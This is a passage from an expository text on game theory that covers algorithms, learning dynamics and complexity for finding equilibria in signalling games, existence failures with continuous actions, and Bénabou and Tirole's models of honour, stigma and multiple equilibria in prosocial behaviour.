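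With n actions and T types there are (2ⁿ − 1) to the power T cases, or about 10¹⁵ for ten actions and five types. Konicki and colleagues describe an earlier algorithm by Azhar, McLennan and Reif that finds sequential equilibria in a similar way. It solves a system of polynomial equations and inequalities for each set of outcomes that could have positive probability, and there can be exponentially many such sets. Graf and colleagues' more recent algorithm solves games exactly with symbolic algebra, but it is also practical only for small games.

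Checking a single candidate is much easier, so an attractive approach is to guess a strategy, improve it repeatedly, and check the result.

### Why alternating between beliefs and best replies can cycle

At λ = 4, repeatedly computing the beliefs a guess generates and switching everyone to a best reply never settles on an equilibrium. The less able should all consult if fewer than two thirds of them do, and should all work alone if more do, so the share who consult jumps between 0% and 100% and never comes near two thirds.

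One remedy is to adjust the share who consult in small steps. Suppose the share changes each round by a tenth of the current payoff difference between consulting and working alone, and the evaluator's belief always matches the current share. Starting from zero, the share reaches 58% after ten rounds and 66% after twenty, and settles at two thirds.

Another remedy is for the evaluator to judge each new group of agents by the average behaviour of all earlier groups. The first group all consult, the second all work alone, and the third all consult, so the average share who consult is 1, then 1/2, then 2/3. After that, the average returns to 2/3 every third round and deviates from it by less and less in between.

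However, a stable average does not prove that an equilibrium exists. The threshold game with the fixed reward rule has no equilibrium, yet its average also keeps returning to two thirds. Whatever method produces a candidate, we still have to check that its actions are optimal and its beliefs are correct.

Averaging also requires more care than in games without inference, because Bayes' rule is not linear. If all of the less able agents consult in one round and a third of them do in the next, the belief after working alone is 1 in the first round and 0.6 in the second, an average of 0.8. But under the average strategy, two thirds of them consult, and the correct belief is 0.75.

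### An algorithm based on regret

Konicki and colleagues adapt counterfactual regret minimisation, a standard method for games with hidden information such as poker, to compute beliefs as well as strategies. Their program plays the game against itself for many rounds. At each decision, it records the player's regret for each action, which is how much more she would have received on average from that action than from the strategy she used. It then shifts probability towards the actions with the highest regret.

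The ordinary method weights these regrets by how likely the other players are to bring the game to that point. A point that nobody reaches has no weight, so unreasonable plans can survive there. Konicki and colleagues instead evaluate each action as if the player had already reached the point, using her beliefs about how she got there. After every round, the program updates those beliefs by Bayes' rule where it applies. Elsewhere, it ranks the possible histories by plausibility and assigns equal probability to the most plausible ones. At the end, it averages the strategies and recomputes the beliefs from the average, which avoids the discrepancy between 0.8 and 0.75 above.

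The resulting beliefs satisfy Bonanno's version of perfect Bayesian equilibrium, which is looser than sequential equilibrium but still restricts beliefs after unexpected actions. Bonanno's version does not include the intuitive criterion. In the consultation example at λ = 4, if the program treated unexpectedly working alone as equally plausible for both types, it would set the belief to 1/2, and everybody consulting would count as a solution.

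Konicki and colleagues prove that the method converges for two-player zero-sum games. After T rounds, the regret at any decision point is at most the range of payoffs times the number of actions there, divided by √T. The running time is proportional to the number of rounds, the size of the game tree, and the square of the largest number of actions.

Reputation games are rarely zero-sum. In the consultation example, the agent can gain quality without any loss to the evaluator. The evidence for games that aren't zero-sum is experimental. Konicki and colleagues ran the program on about 2,000 games in which two players repeatedly choose actions without seeing a chance event that affects their rewards. The smaller version of these games had four possible actions and the larger had five. For each game, they recorded the most that any player could gain by changing her action at a single decision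 point.

| Rounds | Largest gain from deviating, smaller games (average) | Largest gain from deviating, larger games (average) |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.0104 | 0.0113 |
| 1,000 | 0.0080 | 0.0099 |
| 2,000 | 0.0078 | 0.0097 |
| 5,000 | 0.0073 | 0.0096 |

Payoffs in these games are around 10, so the remaining incentive to deviate is about a thousandth of the payoffs, which is small enough for most purposes. However, progress nearly stops after the first thousand rounds. Ten times as many rounds would reduce the zero-sum bound by more than two thirds, but the measured gains from deviating fell by only 30% and 15%. The results therefore support using the method to get close to an equilibrium, but not to reach one exactly. The method usually takes longer than the ordinary regret method, though the times are of the same order of magnitude.

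### Which equilibria do simple learning rules find?

*On the Convergence of First-Order Methods in Signaling Games* studies when players reach an equilibrium by repeatedly adjusting their strategies in whatever direction currently raises their payoffs. This depends on whether the equilibrium is strict, meaning that each type of sender has a single best signal and the receiver has a single best response to each signal. If every signal has positive probability in an equilibrium, that equilibrium attracts nearby strategies if and only if it is strict. This kind of attraction guarantees convergence for two standard families of learning rules.

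This is because small errors don't reverse a strict preference. In the consultation example at λ = 2, when only the less able consult, they prefer consulting by 3 to 2 and the able prefer working alone by 2 to 1. If a few agents behave differently, beliefs shift slightly and everyone's best action stays the same. A player who randomises is indifferent between actions, so even a slight shift in beliefs can make one of them strictly better.

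The experiments compare four learning rules on small games, with 50 runs for each combination of game, rule and type of starting point. In the games with a single pure equilibrium, almost every run reached it. In a version of Spence's job market with both a pooling and a separating equilibrium, every run reached one of them, and the starting point determined which.

The rules did less well in two other games, one of which had several pooling equilibria and no separating one. In that game, under three of the four rules, only about half of the runs that started near an equilibrium reached any equilibrium, compared with more than 80% of those that started at random.

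The other was the reputation game based on Kreps and Wilson, in which the only equilibrium requires both players to randomise. The sender is "sane" with probability 0.6 and otherwise a commitment type who always preys on her rival. A sane sender can accommodate the rival, which is worth 2 to her in equilibrium, or prey on it, which is worth 4 if the rival leaves and 1 if it stays. In equilibrium the sane sender preys two thirds of the time, and the rival stays after two thirds of the attacks.

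Three of the four rules never found this equilibrium, even when they started close to it. If the sane sender preys too often, the rival does better to stay. Preying then becomes unprofitable and she preys less, so preying becomes a sign of a commitment type and the rival does better to leave. That makes preying profitable again. The small steps that worked in the consultation example don't work here, because the rival's behaviour also adjusts gradually and each player responds to the other's past behaviour.

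The rule that succeeded, optimistic mirror ascent, takes an extra step in the same direction after each update, as a prediction of the next change. It reached the equilibrium in every run, typically within 40 to 70 rounds. In a larger version with four types, it succeeded from every starting point near the equilibrium, but needed between 6,033 and 10,630 rounds. From random starting points, it succeeded in 82% of runs, while the other three rules again failed in every run.

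These failures concern the strategies players use at the end of a run, whereas Konicki and colleagues' program reports an average over the whole run, so they are not evidence against that program. They do affect how we interpret equilibrium, because semi-separating equilibria are common in reputation games, and people who adjust by simple trial and error may keep circling around one.

### How hard the problem is in general

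No known algorithm quickly finds a Nash equilibrium in every two-player game. The problem is PPAD-complete, meaning that a fast algorithm for it would yield one for every problem in PPAD, a class of search problems that always have a solution. *On Existence and Computational Complexity of Quasi-strict Equilibria* (2026) notes that if a refinement is guaranteed to exist, it is at least as hard to find, because every refined equilibrium is also a Nash equilibrium.

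With two players, refinement need not make the search harder. *Computational Complexity of Computing a Quasi-Proper Equilibrium* (2021) proves that finding a quasi-proper equilibrium, which is always a sequential equilibrium, is also PPAD-complete. For three or more players, Etessami (2014), in *The complexity of computing a (quasi-)perfect equilibrium*, shows that approximating a sequential equilibrium to a given precision is complete for FIXP_a, a class that covers the approximation of fixed points more generally. The corresponding problems are again PPAD-complete if strategies need only satisfy the equilibrium conditions approximately, though such strategies may be far from any true equilibrium.

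These results describe the worst case among all finite games. Many reputation games have structure that makes an equilibrium much easier to find, and some have one that requires no search. In the consultation example, everybody consulting is an equilibrium at every λ if the evaluator would take working alone as proof of low ability. It is harder to find equilibria with more reasonable beliefs, or to find all the equilibria.

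Finding the best equilibrium can be hard even when finding an equilibrium is trivial. *Algorithmic Cheap Talk* (2023) examines games in which an informed sender passes messages to a receiver, who then acts, and the messages do not themselves affect payoffs. These games always have an equilibrium in which the messages reveal nothing. But approximating the sender's payoff in her best equilibrium to within a certain constant is NP-hard, so a fast method would also solve many problems that computer scientists believe are intractable. If the sender can commit to a strategy in advance, a linear programme finds her best payoff efficiently.

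## Why can equilibrium fail to exist when actions are continuous?

The existence theorem covers agents who choose from a finite list of actions. But models usually let choices such as how long to spend with an adviser take any value in an interval. Beliefs are then harder to define, and some games have no equilibrium even though their payoffs are continuous.

### Beliefs when every action has probability zero

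Suppose agents can forgo any share of a consultation. Able agents choose a share at random between 1/2 and 1, and less able agents choose one at random between 0 and 1/2. Any exact share, such as 0.7, has probability zero, so Bayes' rule is undefined after every action. If equilibrium required Bayes' rule only after actions with positive probability, the evaluator could believe that an agent who forgoes 0.7 is less able, although only able agents forgo that share.

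Jung (2010), in *Perfect Regular Equilibrium*, shows that a simple extension of perfect Bayesian equilibrium to continuous actions can go wrong because Bayes' rule has such limited application. He replaces the rule with a regular conditional probability. In a game with one informed agent, this means that for every set B of actions,

probability that she is able and acts within B = ∫ μ(a) dF(a), taken over B,

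where F is the overall distribution of actions. The beliefs must therefore add up correctly over every set of actions, even if no single action has positive probability. If the types' actions have densities h(a) and l(a), the familiar formula satisfies this condition, with densities in place of probabilities. (*Perfect regular equilibrium* (2020), the published version, adds conditions under which such an equilibrium exists.)

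The condition fixes beliefs only up to a set of actions with total probability zero. For example, changing the belief at exactly 0.7 changes no integral. A statistician can ignore such a change, but an agent can choose exactly 0.7, and she will if the belief there is unusually favourable. The optimality condition must therefore hold at every action.

Myerson and Reny (2020), in *Perfect Conditional ε-Equilibria of Multi-Stage Games*, give an example of the trouble this freedom can cause. Chance draws two independent numbers, each evenly distributed between −1 and 3. The first player sees the first number and chooses 1 or −1. The second player sees that choice but neither number, and also chooses 1 or −1. The first player wants the choices to match. The second player's payoff is her choice times the second number. That number is 1 on average, so she should always choose 1, and he should do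 the same to match her.

Yet their main solution concept also allows an odd equilibrium in which he chooses −1 unless the first number is exactly −1, and she does the opposite of what he does. She takes a choice of 1 as proof that the first number was −1, and assumes that the second was −1 too. She can assume this even though the numbers are independent, because independence determines the distribution of the second number given the first only for *almost* every value of the first. Myerson and Reny can exclude this equilibrium by requiring small disturbances of the two numbers to be independent as well.

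Trembles are also harder to use. Kreps and Wilson's definition of sequential equilibrium relies on strategies that give every action positive probability, and no such strategy exists when the actions are all the numbers in an interval. At most ten actions can each have probability 1/10 or more, at most a hundred can have 1/100 or more, and so on. The actions with positive probability can therefore be put in a list, but no list contains every number in an interval.

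A common substitute, which *A general definition of perfect equilibrium* (2025) describes, is to give positive probability to every open set of actions, and so to every interval, however short. Myerson and Reny show that this can be too lenient. In their example, chance draws a number between 0 and 1, and two players who see everything so far each name a number in turn. Both get 1 if all three numbers are equal and 0 otherwise. The substitute allows both players to ignore the draw and name numbers at random. The second player would want to complete a match that the first had begun, but a random number has no chance of beginning one, so the definition never checks her response to it. (This would not matter if people's choices were always slightly imprecise, since the first player could not then hit the number exactly.)

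Myerson and Reny instead use families of trembles in which each particular action eventually gets positive probability, though never all actions at once. They let chance tremble too, because an observer's beliefs can contradict each other if only players tremble. Suppose an observer sees a number between 0 and 1 that comes either from a player or, if the player opts out, from chance, and that the player always opts out in equilibrium. Chance gives each exact number probability zero, so if only the player trembles, the observer must attribute every number she might see to the player. Yet before she looks, she is certain that the number will come from chance.

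### A game with continuous payoffs and no equilibrium

Better definitions of belief do not guarantee an equilibrium. Greinecker, Meier and Podczeck (2026), in *Sequential Equilibria in a Class of Infinite Extensive Form Games*, work through an example that is essentially due to van Damme (1987) and Manelli (1996). Ann's type t is 1 or −1 with equal probability. She learns it and chooses a number a from −1 to 1. Bob sees a but not t, and chooses b, which is 1 or −1. The payoffs are

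Ann: −|t − b + a|  Bob: a × b.

Bob's best response is to match the sign of a, and he is indifferent if a is 0. Ann's type does not enter his payoff, so no belief about it could change his response. We therefore cannot support an equilibrium by choosing suitable beliefs after unexpected actions, as we could in other games.

Type 1 wants Bob to choose 1. Any positive a achieves this, and her loss is then a. With a negative a, he would choose −1 and she would lose at least 1. She therefore wants the smallest positive number, but there isn't one, because 0.01 is better than 0.1 and 0.001 is better still. Type −1 likewise wants the negative number closest to zero, which doesn't exist either.

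This leaves zero as the only action that could be optimal for either type. Let r be the probability that Bob chooses 1 after seeing zero. By choosing zero, type 1 loses 2(1 − r) on average and type −1 loses 2r. Each could make her loss as small as she likes by choosing a number of her own sign close enough to zero. So zero is optimal for type 1 only if r = 1, and for type −1 only if r = 0. Both types would have to choose zero in equilibrium, but r cannot be both 1 and 0, so there is no perfect Bayesian equilibrium.

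These payoffs never jump when Ann changes a and Bob's choice stays the same, unlike the threshold rewards that prevented equilibrium before. Van Damme showed that the game even has a Nash equilibrium if Bob may respond badly to numbers near zero. For example, type 1 can choose 1/2 and type −1 can choose −1/2 if Bob would toss a coin after any number in between. Ann would lose at least 1 on average by switching to such a number, so she keeps her original choice. But after 0.1, for instance, Bob would do better to choose 1 than to toss a coin.

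### Information that vanishes in the limit

Suppose Ann can choose only multiples of 1/n. Then she has a smallest positive action, and an equilibrium exists. Type 1 chooses 1/n, type −1 chooses −1/n, and Bob matches the sign (and tosses a coin after zero). Bob believes Ann is type 1 with probability 1 after seeing 1/n and with probability 0 after seeing −1/n, however large n is.

As n grows, both actions approach zero. But if both types choose zero, that action leaves the probability at 1/2, so the posteriors do not converge to the posterior at the limit. With finitely many actions, this could happen only after an action whose probability shrank to zero. Here each action has probability 1/2 for every n, and the problem arises because two different actions become the same action in the limit.

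In the equilibria where actions are multiples of 1/n, Bob's choice always equals Ann's type. In the limit it would still have to, but both types choose zero, so Bob sees nothing that distinguishes them. Myerson and Reny call this strategic entanglement. Later players use fine details of earlier actions to coordinate, and the coordination remains in the limit even though those details disappear.

Greinecker and colleagues trace this and several related failures to one source, which they call informational discontinuity. In another of their examples, it rules out even a Nash equilibrium. Bob secretly picks 0 or 1 while Ann picks a number x from 0 to 1. She then sees x times Bob's number and guesses what he picked. Ann loses x whatever she guesses. If she guesses wrong, she loses another 1 and Bob gains 1. Any positive x tells her Bob's number, so she could always do better with a smaller positive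 x, and no positive x is optimal. If she chose zero, she would learn nothing, and Bob could make her wrong half the time by picking at random. She would then do better by choosing 0.01.

### Repairs and their price

Equilibrium fails to exist in the first game because Ann has to use an action that lowers her payoff to tell Bob her type. One fix is to let her also send a message that doesn't directly affect anyone's payoff. Both types then choose zero, type 1 sends the message "1", type −1 sends "−1", and Bob, who is indifferent after zero, follows the message. Ann tells the truth because lying would lower her payoff by 2. Iorio and Manelli prove in *Sequential Equilibria and Cheap Talk in Infinite Signaling Games* that adding such cheap talk restores existence in signalling games with infinitely many actions.

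Adding cheap talk changes the game. Iorio and Manelli show that the difference is minor if there are enough signals, because players can then come close to any cheap-talk outcome without talking. Ann, for example, can reveal her type by choosing 0.001 or −0.001. If zero were her only action, Bob could learn her type only from messages, and without them she would lose 1 on average instead of nothing. Myerson and Reny warn that in general cheap talk can add equilibria that are not even approximate equilibria of the original game.

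The theorem mentioned earlier on auctions and other games with jumps in payoffs similarly uses messages to find a tie-breaking rule that depends on private information. The *Supplement to Corrigendum to "Communication and Equilibrium in Discontinuous Games of Incomplete Information"* (Jackson, Simon and colleagues, 2004) corrects a claim about one example and several steps of the theorem's proof.

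Another repair keeps the game but weakens the equilibrium requirement. In an ε-equilibrium, no player can gain more than ε by deviating. If type 1 chooses ε, type −1 chooses −ε and Bob matches the sign, neither type can gain more than ε, because the best either could do is lose nothing. Myerson and Reny extend this idea to multistage games by requiring near-optimal behaviour after every event that small trembles could bring about, and they prove that such equilibria exist in a large class of games.

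Letting ε shrink may not produce an exact equilibrium, because the strategies may have no limit. Myerson and Reny therefore take limits of the probabilities of outcomes. In Ann's game, type 1 chooses a positive number for every ε, so in the limit her number is positive with probability 1. It is also below 0.1 with probability 1, below 0.01 with probability 1, and so on, although no positive number is below all of these bounds. Such probabilities are only finitely additive, which means that they add up correctly for finitely many separate events but not always for infinitely many. Greinecker and colleagues object that nobody can construct an explicit example of such a probability measure, so economists cannot work with it directly.

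Replacing the interval with a fine grid and solving the resulting finite game can give misleading results, as an example from Myerson and Reny shows. Chance draws 1 with probability 1/4 and 2 with probability 3/4. Before learning the draw, the first player chooses x between 0 and 1. The second player sees x if the draw was 1 and x² if it was 2, and tries to guess the draw. The first player's payoff is 1 if the second player guesses 1, and 0 otherwise.

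On a grid, the first player can choose the largest value below 1, say 0.99. No value on the grid has 0.99 as its square, so a second player who sees 0.99 knows that the draw was 1. This guarantees the first player at least 1/4, and Myerson and Reny show that he gets exactly 1/4 in equilibrium, however fine the grid. In the continuous game he could choose √0.99 instead, and the second player would see 0.99 whenever the draw was 2. If she still guessed 1, he would get at least 3/4. She cannot be fooled in equilibrium, and he gets 0 in every Nash equilibrium of the continuous game. An approximate equilibrium avoids the grid's error because it compares each player's strategy with every strategy available to that player in the original game.

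The last repair makes the observation slightly imprecise. Suppose Bob sees a plus a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 0.1, and matches the sign of what he sees. Type 1 loses a, and a further 2 if the error makes her number look negative, so her average loss is

a + 2 × probability that the error is below −a.

Moving closer to zero now increases the risk that Bob misreads her. Her loss is smallest at about a = 0.20, where he misreads her 2% of the time. Type −1 chooses about −0.20, and these choices form an equilibrium. With a standard deviation of 0.01, the best choices are about 0.03 and −0.03, but without any error there is no equilibrium.

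Greinecker and colleagues prove that a sequential equilibrium exists whenever payoffs are continuous and what players see has a probability density that varies continuously with earlier actions. They build on Fabbri and Moroni, who find that in many games any amount of idiosyncratic noise is enough. The theorem does not cover a continuous action that others observe perfectly, which is the usual assumption in reputation games. It also provides no usable beliefs in the limit, so one cannot apply tests such as the intuitive criterion, which judge an equilibrium by whether its beliefs are plausible.

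Noise can also change the model's predictions. If one firm sets its output first and a rival observes it exactly, the first firm gains by producing more, because the rival then produces less. If the rival instead observes that output with a small error, this advantage disappears in an equilibrium where neither firm randomises. The rival already knows what the first firm is supposed to produce and attributes small discrepancies to error, so the first firm could change its output slightly without changing the rival's response. Greinecker and colleagues show that when the error is small enough, the first firm keeps almost its full advantage in every sequential equilibrium, but such an equilibrium must involve randomisation.

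### Why many reputation games escape

Ann's two types want opposite responses from Bob, whereas in most reputation games every type wants the evaluator to think well of her. This shared preference removes the problem. Apart from their effect on reputation, two almost identical actions give an agent almost the same payoff. If one led to a clearly better reputation, every type would choose it over the other. So if agents use both, the two actions must lead to almost the same belief. As the two actions converge, so do the beliefs, and the posterior at the limit action equals the limit of the posteriors.

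With two types and payoffs that are continuous in actions and beliefs, equilibria on ever finer grids therefore lead to an equilibrium of the continuous game. If the agent takes an action that neither type takes in equilibrium, the evaluator can assume that the agent is the less able type, which makes deviating as unattractive as possible.

Iorio and Manelli (1993) show that a limit of equilibrium outcomes is an equilibrium outcome if some strategies in the limit game can produce it. They use this result to prove that equilibria exist in strongly monotonic signalling games. *The never-a-weak-best-response test in infinite signaling games* gives conditions under which the limit also passes strict refinements, including the intuitive criterion.

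Athey (2001) reaches a similar conclusion by assuming a single crossing condition. Roughly, if the other players' actions rise with their types, a player's best action must rise with her own type. With finitely many actions, each player's strategy is then a list of the types at which she switches to the next action. As the gaps between actions shrink, some sequence of equilibrium lists converges, and if payoffs are continuous, the limit is an equilibrium of the continuous game in which nobody randomises. Her applications include signalling games with noise.

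### The least costly way to separate

In the consultation example, suppose an agent can forgo any fraction a of the consultation. A less able agent loses 3a by doing so, and an able one loses a. With λ = 2, a less able agent receives 3(1 − a) + 2μ(a) and an able one receives (1 − a) + 2μ(a).

In a separating equilibrium, the less able have no reputation to protect, so they consult fully and get 3. If the able forgo a fraction a\*, a less able agent who imitated them would get 3(1 − a\*) + 2. To deter her, this must be at most 3, so a\* must be at least 2/3. If the evaluator thinks that anyone who forgoes less than a\* is less able, any a\* from 2/3 to 1 gives an equilibrium. Only the smallest, a\* = 2/3, survives the intuitive criterion. Suppose able agents forwent 0.8 and one agent forwent 0.7 instead. A less able agent would not gain from forgoing 0.7 even if it convinced the evaluator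 that she was able, so the evaluator should conclude that the agent who did so is able.

At exactly 2/3, a less able agent is indifferent between imitating and not, because imitating gives her 1 + 2 = 3. The equilibrium requires that no less able agent imitates. If a tenth of them did, the belief after 2/3 would fall to 1/1.1 and imitating would give them only about 2.8, so they would stop. If we instead assumed that indifferent agents always imitate, the able agents would want the smallest fraction *above* 2/3. No such fraction exists, so we would have Ann's problem again.

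Restricting actions to a grid shows why the limit works here. If agents can forgo only multiples of 0.1, the able forgo 0.7. They forgo 0.67 with multiples of 0.01 and 0.667 with multiples of 0.001. These fractions approach 2/3, while the less able stay at zero. The two types' actions cannot merge, because the less able would start imitating the able long before the actions met. The evaluator can therefore still tell the types apart in the limit.

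The finer choice helps able agents. When they could only consult fully or work alone, they got 2 under separation at λ = 2. Now they consult a third as much as they would under full consultation and get 2⅓. The less able get 3 either way, so the average quality gain rises from 1.5 to about 1.67.

Making the choice continuous also removes an equilibrium. When the choice was all-or-nothing and λ = 2, everybody consulting was an equilibrium whatever the evaluator would infer about an agent who worked alone. Now an able agent can forgo 40% of the consultation. She would lose 0.4 by doing so, but proving her ability would improve her reputation by an amount worth 1. A less able agent would lose 1.2, which is more than the same improvement is worth. The evaluator should therefore conclude that an agent who forgoes 40% is able, so everybody consulting fails the intuitive criterion.

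This separation depends on which type values the consultation more. Suppose instead that it were worth 3 to the able and 1 to the less able. To deter imitation, the able would have to forgo twice the whole consultation, which is impossible, so this kind of separation can't occur in equilibrium. An equilibrium still exists in which everybody consults fully and the evaluator takes any smaller consultation as a sign of low ability, as he should under D1. In this example, an equilibrium exists because all types want a better reputation, but the able can prove their ability only if they lose less than the less able do by forgoing consultation.

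Cho and Sobel use both properties and assume that better types receive better responses. The general theorem that guarantees strategically stable outcomes covers only finite games, so for infinite games they directly construct an equilibrium that satisfies D1. Further conditions make its outcome unique. The equilibrium separates as many types as possible, but the highest types may have to pool if the signal has an upper limit.

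In the consultation example, the able must forgo a fraction λ/3 of the consultation to deter imitation, so they reach that limit at λ = 3, when they forgo all of it. At λ = 4, even working alone does not deter all the less able from imitating them, and the outcome under D1 is the same as with the all-or-nothing choice.

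## How many equilibria can there be when types vary continuously?

The consultation example has only two types but three equilibria at λ = 1.5. In *Incentives and Prosocial Behavior* (2006), Bénabou and Tirole let types vary continuously while the action remains a yes-or-no choice. The number of equilibria then depends on the distribution of types and on how much people care about their reputations.

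### The cutoff equation

Each person decides whether to do a good deed, such as giving blood. The deed costs her c, after subtracting any payment, and she values doing it at v, which only she knows. The public sees whether she does it and estimates v. Her payoff from reputation is λ times this estimate, so in total she gets

- v − c + λ × (average value of those who act) if she acts,
- λ × (average value of those who do not) if she does not.

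As with consulting, the effect on reputation is the same for everyone, so people whose value is above some cutoff x act and the rest do not. Bénabou and Tirole call the reputational benefit of acting *honour*. It is the amount by which the average value of those who act exceeds the population average. *Stigma* is the amount by which the average value of those who do not act falls short of the population average. Honour and stigma add up to the gap between the two groups' averages, Δ(x). A person exactly at the cutoff is indifferent, so

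x + λΔ(x) = c.

The left side is what acting is worth to the person at the cutoff, including the effect on her reputation. If it always rises with x, at most one cutoff satisfies the equation. If it is above c for every x, everyone acts, and if it is below c for every x, nobody does. But the gap may shrink as x rises, and where it shrinks by more than 1/λ for each unit of x, the left side falls and several cutoffs may satisfy the equation.

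### Two distributions

Suppose first that values are uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. Those who act have an average value of (1 + x)/2 and the others x/2, so the gap is 1/2 for any cutoff x. The only solution is x = c − λ/2. At λ = 3 and c = 1.9, the cutoff is 0.4 and 60% of people act.

Now suppose that high values are more common, with density 2v, so that a share x² of people have values below x. The two averages are

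(2/3) × (1 + x + x²)/(1 + x) and 2x/3,

and the gap between them is Δ(x) = 2/[3(1 + x)], which falls as x rises. At λ = 3 and c = 1.9, the equation becomes

x + 2/(1 + x) = 1.9, or x² − 0.9x + 0.1 = 0.

Its solutions are about 0.13, where 98% of people act, and 0.77, where 41% do.

There is also an equilibrium in which everyone acts. The average value is then 2/3. If the public would assume that anyone who abstained had a value of 0, acting improves a person's reputation by 2/3, which is worth 2. This is more than the cost, so even someone who places no value on the deed does it. The equilibrium depends on this harsh belief, because she would abstain if the public's estimate after abstaining were above about 0.03. D1 supports the harsh belief, since people with the lowest values are the most tempted to abstain. (Under D1 it is not an equilibrium for nobody to act. The public would assume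 that anyone who acted had a value of 1, and for such a person acting would be worth 1 + 3 × 1/3 = 2.)

With this density, the left side of the equation always rises if λ is below 3/2, so there is only one equilibrium. If λ is above 6, the left side always falls, and there can be three equilibria. At λ = 9 and c = 5, for example, everyone acts in one, nobody acts in another, and the third has a cutoff of 0.27. For λ between 3/2 and 6, the left side can first fall and then rise, as it does at λ = 3. Bénabou and Tirole's formula makes the curve U-shaped in this range, although they describe it as hump-shaped. Other distributions can make the left side rise and fall many times, so there is no general limit on the number of equilibria.

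### Stability when the public is slightly wrong

Suppose the public's conjecture about the cutoff is slightly wrong. If the public expects a cutoff of x, people act when their value is at least c − λΔ(x), which is 1.9 − 2/(1 + x) in the example. Suppose also that the public then sees how many people acted and adopts the actual cutoff as its next conjecture.

| First conjecture | Next three cutoffs | Eventual outcome |
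|---|---|---|
| 0.11 | 0.10, 0.08, 0.05 | Everyone acts |
| 0.15 | 0.16, 0.18, 0.20 | Cutoff of 0.77 |
| 0.70 | 0.72, 0.74, 0.75 | Cutoff of 0.77 |
| 0.80 | 0.79, 0.78, 0.78 | Cutoff of 0.77 |

The equilibrium at 0.13 is unstable, because a small mistake in either direction grows. The other two are stable. More generally, an equilibrium cutoff is stable if the left side of the equation is rising there and unstable if it is falling. (Where the gap itself rises steeply with x, this holds only if behaviour adjusts gradually, since a full adjustment each time could overshoot by more than the original mistake.)

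### Complements and substitutes

When more people act, the newcomers have higher values than those who still abstain but lower values than those already acting. The average value therefore falls in both groups, so honour shrinks and stigma grows. The following figures are for the density 2v.

| Cutoff | Share who act | Honour | Stigma | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 36% | 0.24 | 0.13 | 0.37 |
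| 0.5 | 75% | 0.11 | 0.33 | 0.44 |
| 0.1 | 99% | 0.01 | 0.60 | 0.61 |

As more people act, stigma grows faster than honour shrinks, because few people have low values. At a cutoff of 0.5, abstainers make up a quarter of the population. If another 1% of the population starts to act, the average value falls by about 0.007 among abstainers and 0.004 among those who act. Each person who acts therefore increases the pressure on others to act, which makes their actions *strategic complements*. If honour shrinks faster than stigma grows, the pressure falls as more people act, and their actions are *strategic substitutes*.

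Actions are complements everywhere if the density of values rises throughout, and substitutes everywhere if it falls throughout. If the density has a single peak, the gap is usually smallest for acts that many people do and many do not. In *Laws and Norms*, Bénabou and Tirole call these acts "modal", and distinguish them from "respectable" acts, which all but the worst people do, and "admirable" acts, which only the best do. Not mistreating one's children is respectable, and the pressure to conform grows as more parents treat theirs well. Donating a kidney to a stranger is admirable, and would bring less honour if it were common.

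In *A theory of esteem based peer pressure* (2019), Adriani and Sonderegger find that the pattern reverses when the distribution is U-shaped, as in a city of rich and poor with hardly any middle class. The pressure to buy a status symbol is then greatest when about half the population owns one. They also find that the pressure is weaker if either tail of the distribution is missing. For example, a selective school has no very weak pupils, so failing to stand out there brings less stigma.

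Complementarity produces several equilibria only if it is strong enough to make the left side of the cutoff equation fall. Bénabou and Tirole show that the left side cannot fall when λ is 1 or less and the density is log-concave, as the uniform, normal and 2v densities are.

The extra equilibria can also disappear when a few people have excuses the public cannot see. Suppose 10% of people cannot act, whatever their values, and the public cannot tell who they are. If everyone else acts, the public attributes any failure to act to an excuse, so abstaining carries no stigma and people with low values stop acting. With density 2v, λ = 3 and c = 1.9, the only equilibrium then has a cutoff of about 0.86, and about a quarter of those who can act do so. Bénabou and Tirole prove more generally that unobserved excuses make multiple equilibria less likely, while unobserved compulsion to act makes them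 more likely.

### How a small change in cost can shift behaviour

Even where the equilibrium is stable, complementarity amplifies the effect of a change in cost. For each unit by which the cost falls, the cutoff falls by

1/[1 + λΔ′(x)],

where Δ′(x) is the slope of the gap. Bénabou and Tirole call this the social multiplier. At the cutoff of 0.77, it is about 2.8. If we reverse the distribution, so that low values are the common ones and the density is 2(1 − v), the only equilibrium at the same λ and c has a cutoff of 0.53. The multiplier there is about 0.5, because each newcomer makes acting less impressive.

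The multiplier describes small movements of a single equilibrium, but equilibria can also disappear. With the density 2v and λ = 3, the left side of the equation is 2 at both ends of the range and falls to a minimum of about 1.83 in between. If 41% of people act at a cost of 1.9, the share rises to 79% as the cost falls to 1.83. At a cost of 1.82, the only remaining equilibrium is for everyone to act. Everyone then continues to act if the cost returns to 1.9, so the same cost can produce different behaviour depending on what came before. If the cost rises above 2, the only equilibrium is for nobody to act.

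A temporary change can have lasting effects even when there is only one equilibrium. In *Laws and Norms*, Bénabou and Tirole describe a study by Besley, Jensen and Persson (2023) of local taxes in Britain. Evasion was about 3% before an unpopular poll tax replaced the property-based tax from 1990 to 1993. It rose to about 15% and then declined slowly, but was still above its old level in 2009. We would expect a slow recovery if people's decisions to pay are complements. But the decline suggests a gradual return to the old equilibrium rather than a move to a second stable one.

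### Shaming and loss of control

A government can try to encourage good behaviour by making it more visible, which raises λ. Critics object that the government cannot control how the public responds. Whitman wrote in 1998 that there is "no rhyme or limit to the terms the public may impose". Mazyaki and van der Weele (2018), in *On Esteem-Based Incentives*, interpret this loss of control as the appearance of several stable equilibria.

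This can happen, for example, when types have density 2v and the cost is 1.9. At λ = 2.8, the only equilibrium has 12% of people acting. At λ = 3, there is an equilibrium in which 41% act and another in which everyone does. At λ = 3.2, everyone acts. A government that raises λ from 2.8 to 3 therefore cannot use the model to predict whether participation will roughly triple or become universal.

Mazyaki and van der Weele assume a bell-shaped distribution of values. Multiple equilibria then require strong reputational incentives and a cost that is neither very low nor very high. In the additional equilibria, most people comply and the few who offend face severe stigma, which Mazyaki and van der Weele compare to mob justice. These equilibria are more likely when people's values are similar and less likely for heroic acts, so medals are unlikely to produce them.

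Ali and Bénabou (2020), in *Image versus Information*, offer another explanation for the unpredictability of shaming that does not rely on multiple equilibria. People's concern about social sanctions varies unpredictably. Greater visibility amplifies the effects of this variation and makes it harder for the government to learn what people value, because their behaviour increasingly reflects fear of disapproval. An unexpected public reaction is therefore weak evidence that a second equilibrium exists.

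The equilibrium with more good deeds is also not necessarily better. At λ = 3 and c = 1.9, the people who act only when everyone does value the deed at 0.51 on average but incur a cost of 1.9. The average reputation is the same in both equilibria, so the extra deeds are worthwhile only if each one benefits other people by more than about 1.39.

### Choosing among the equilibria

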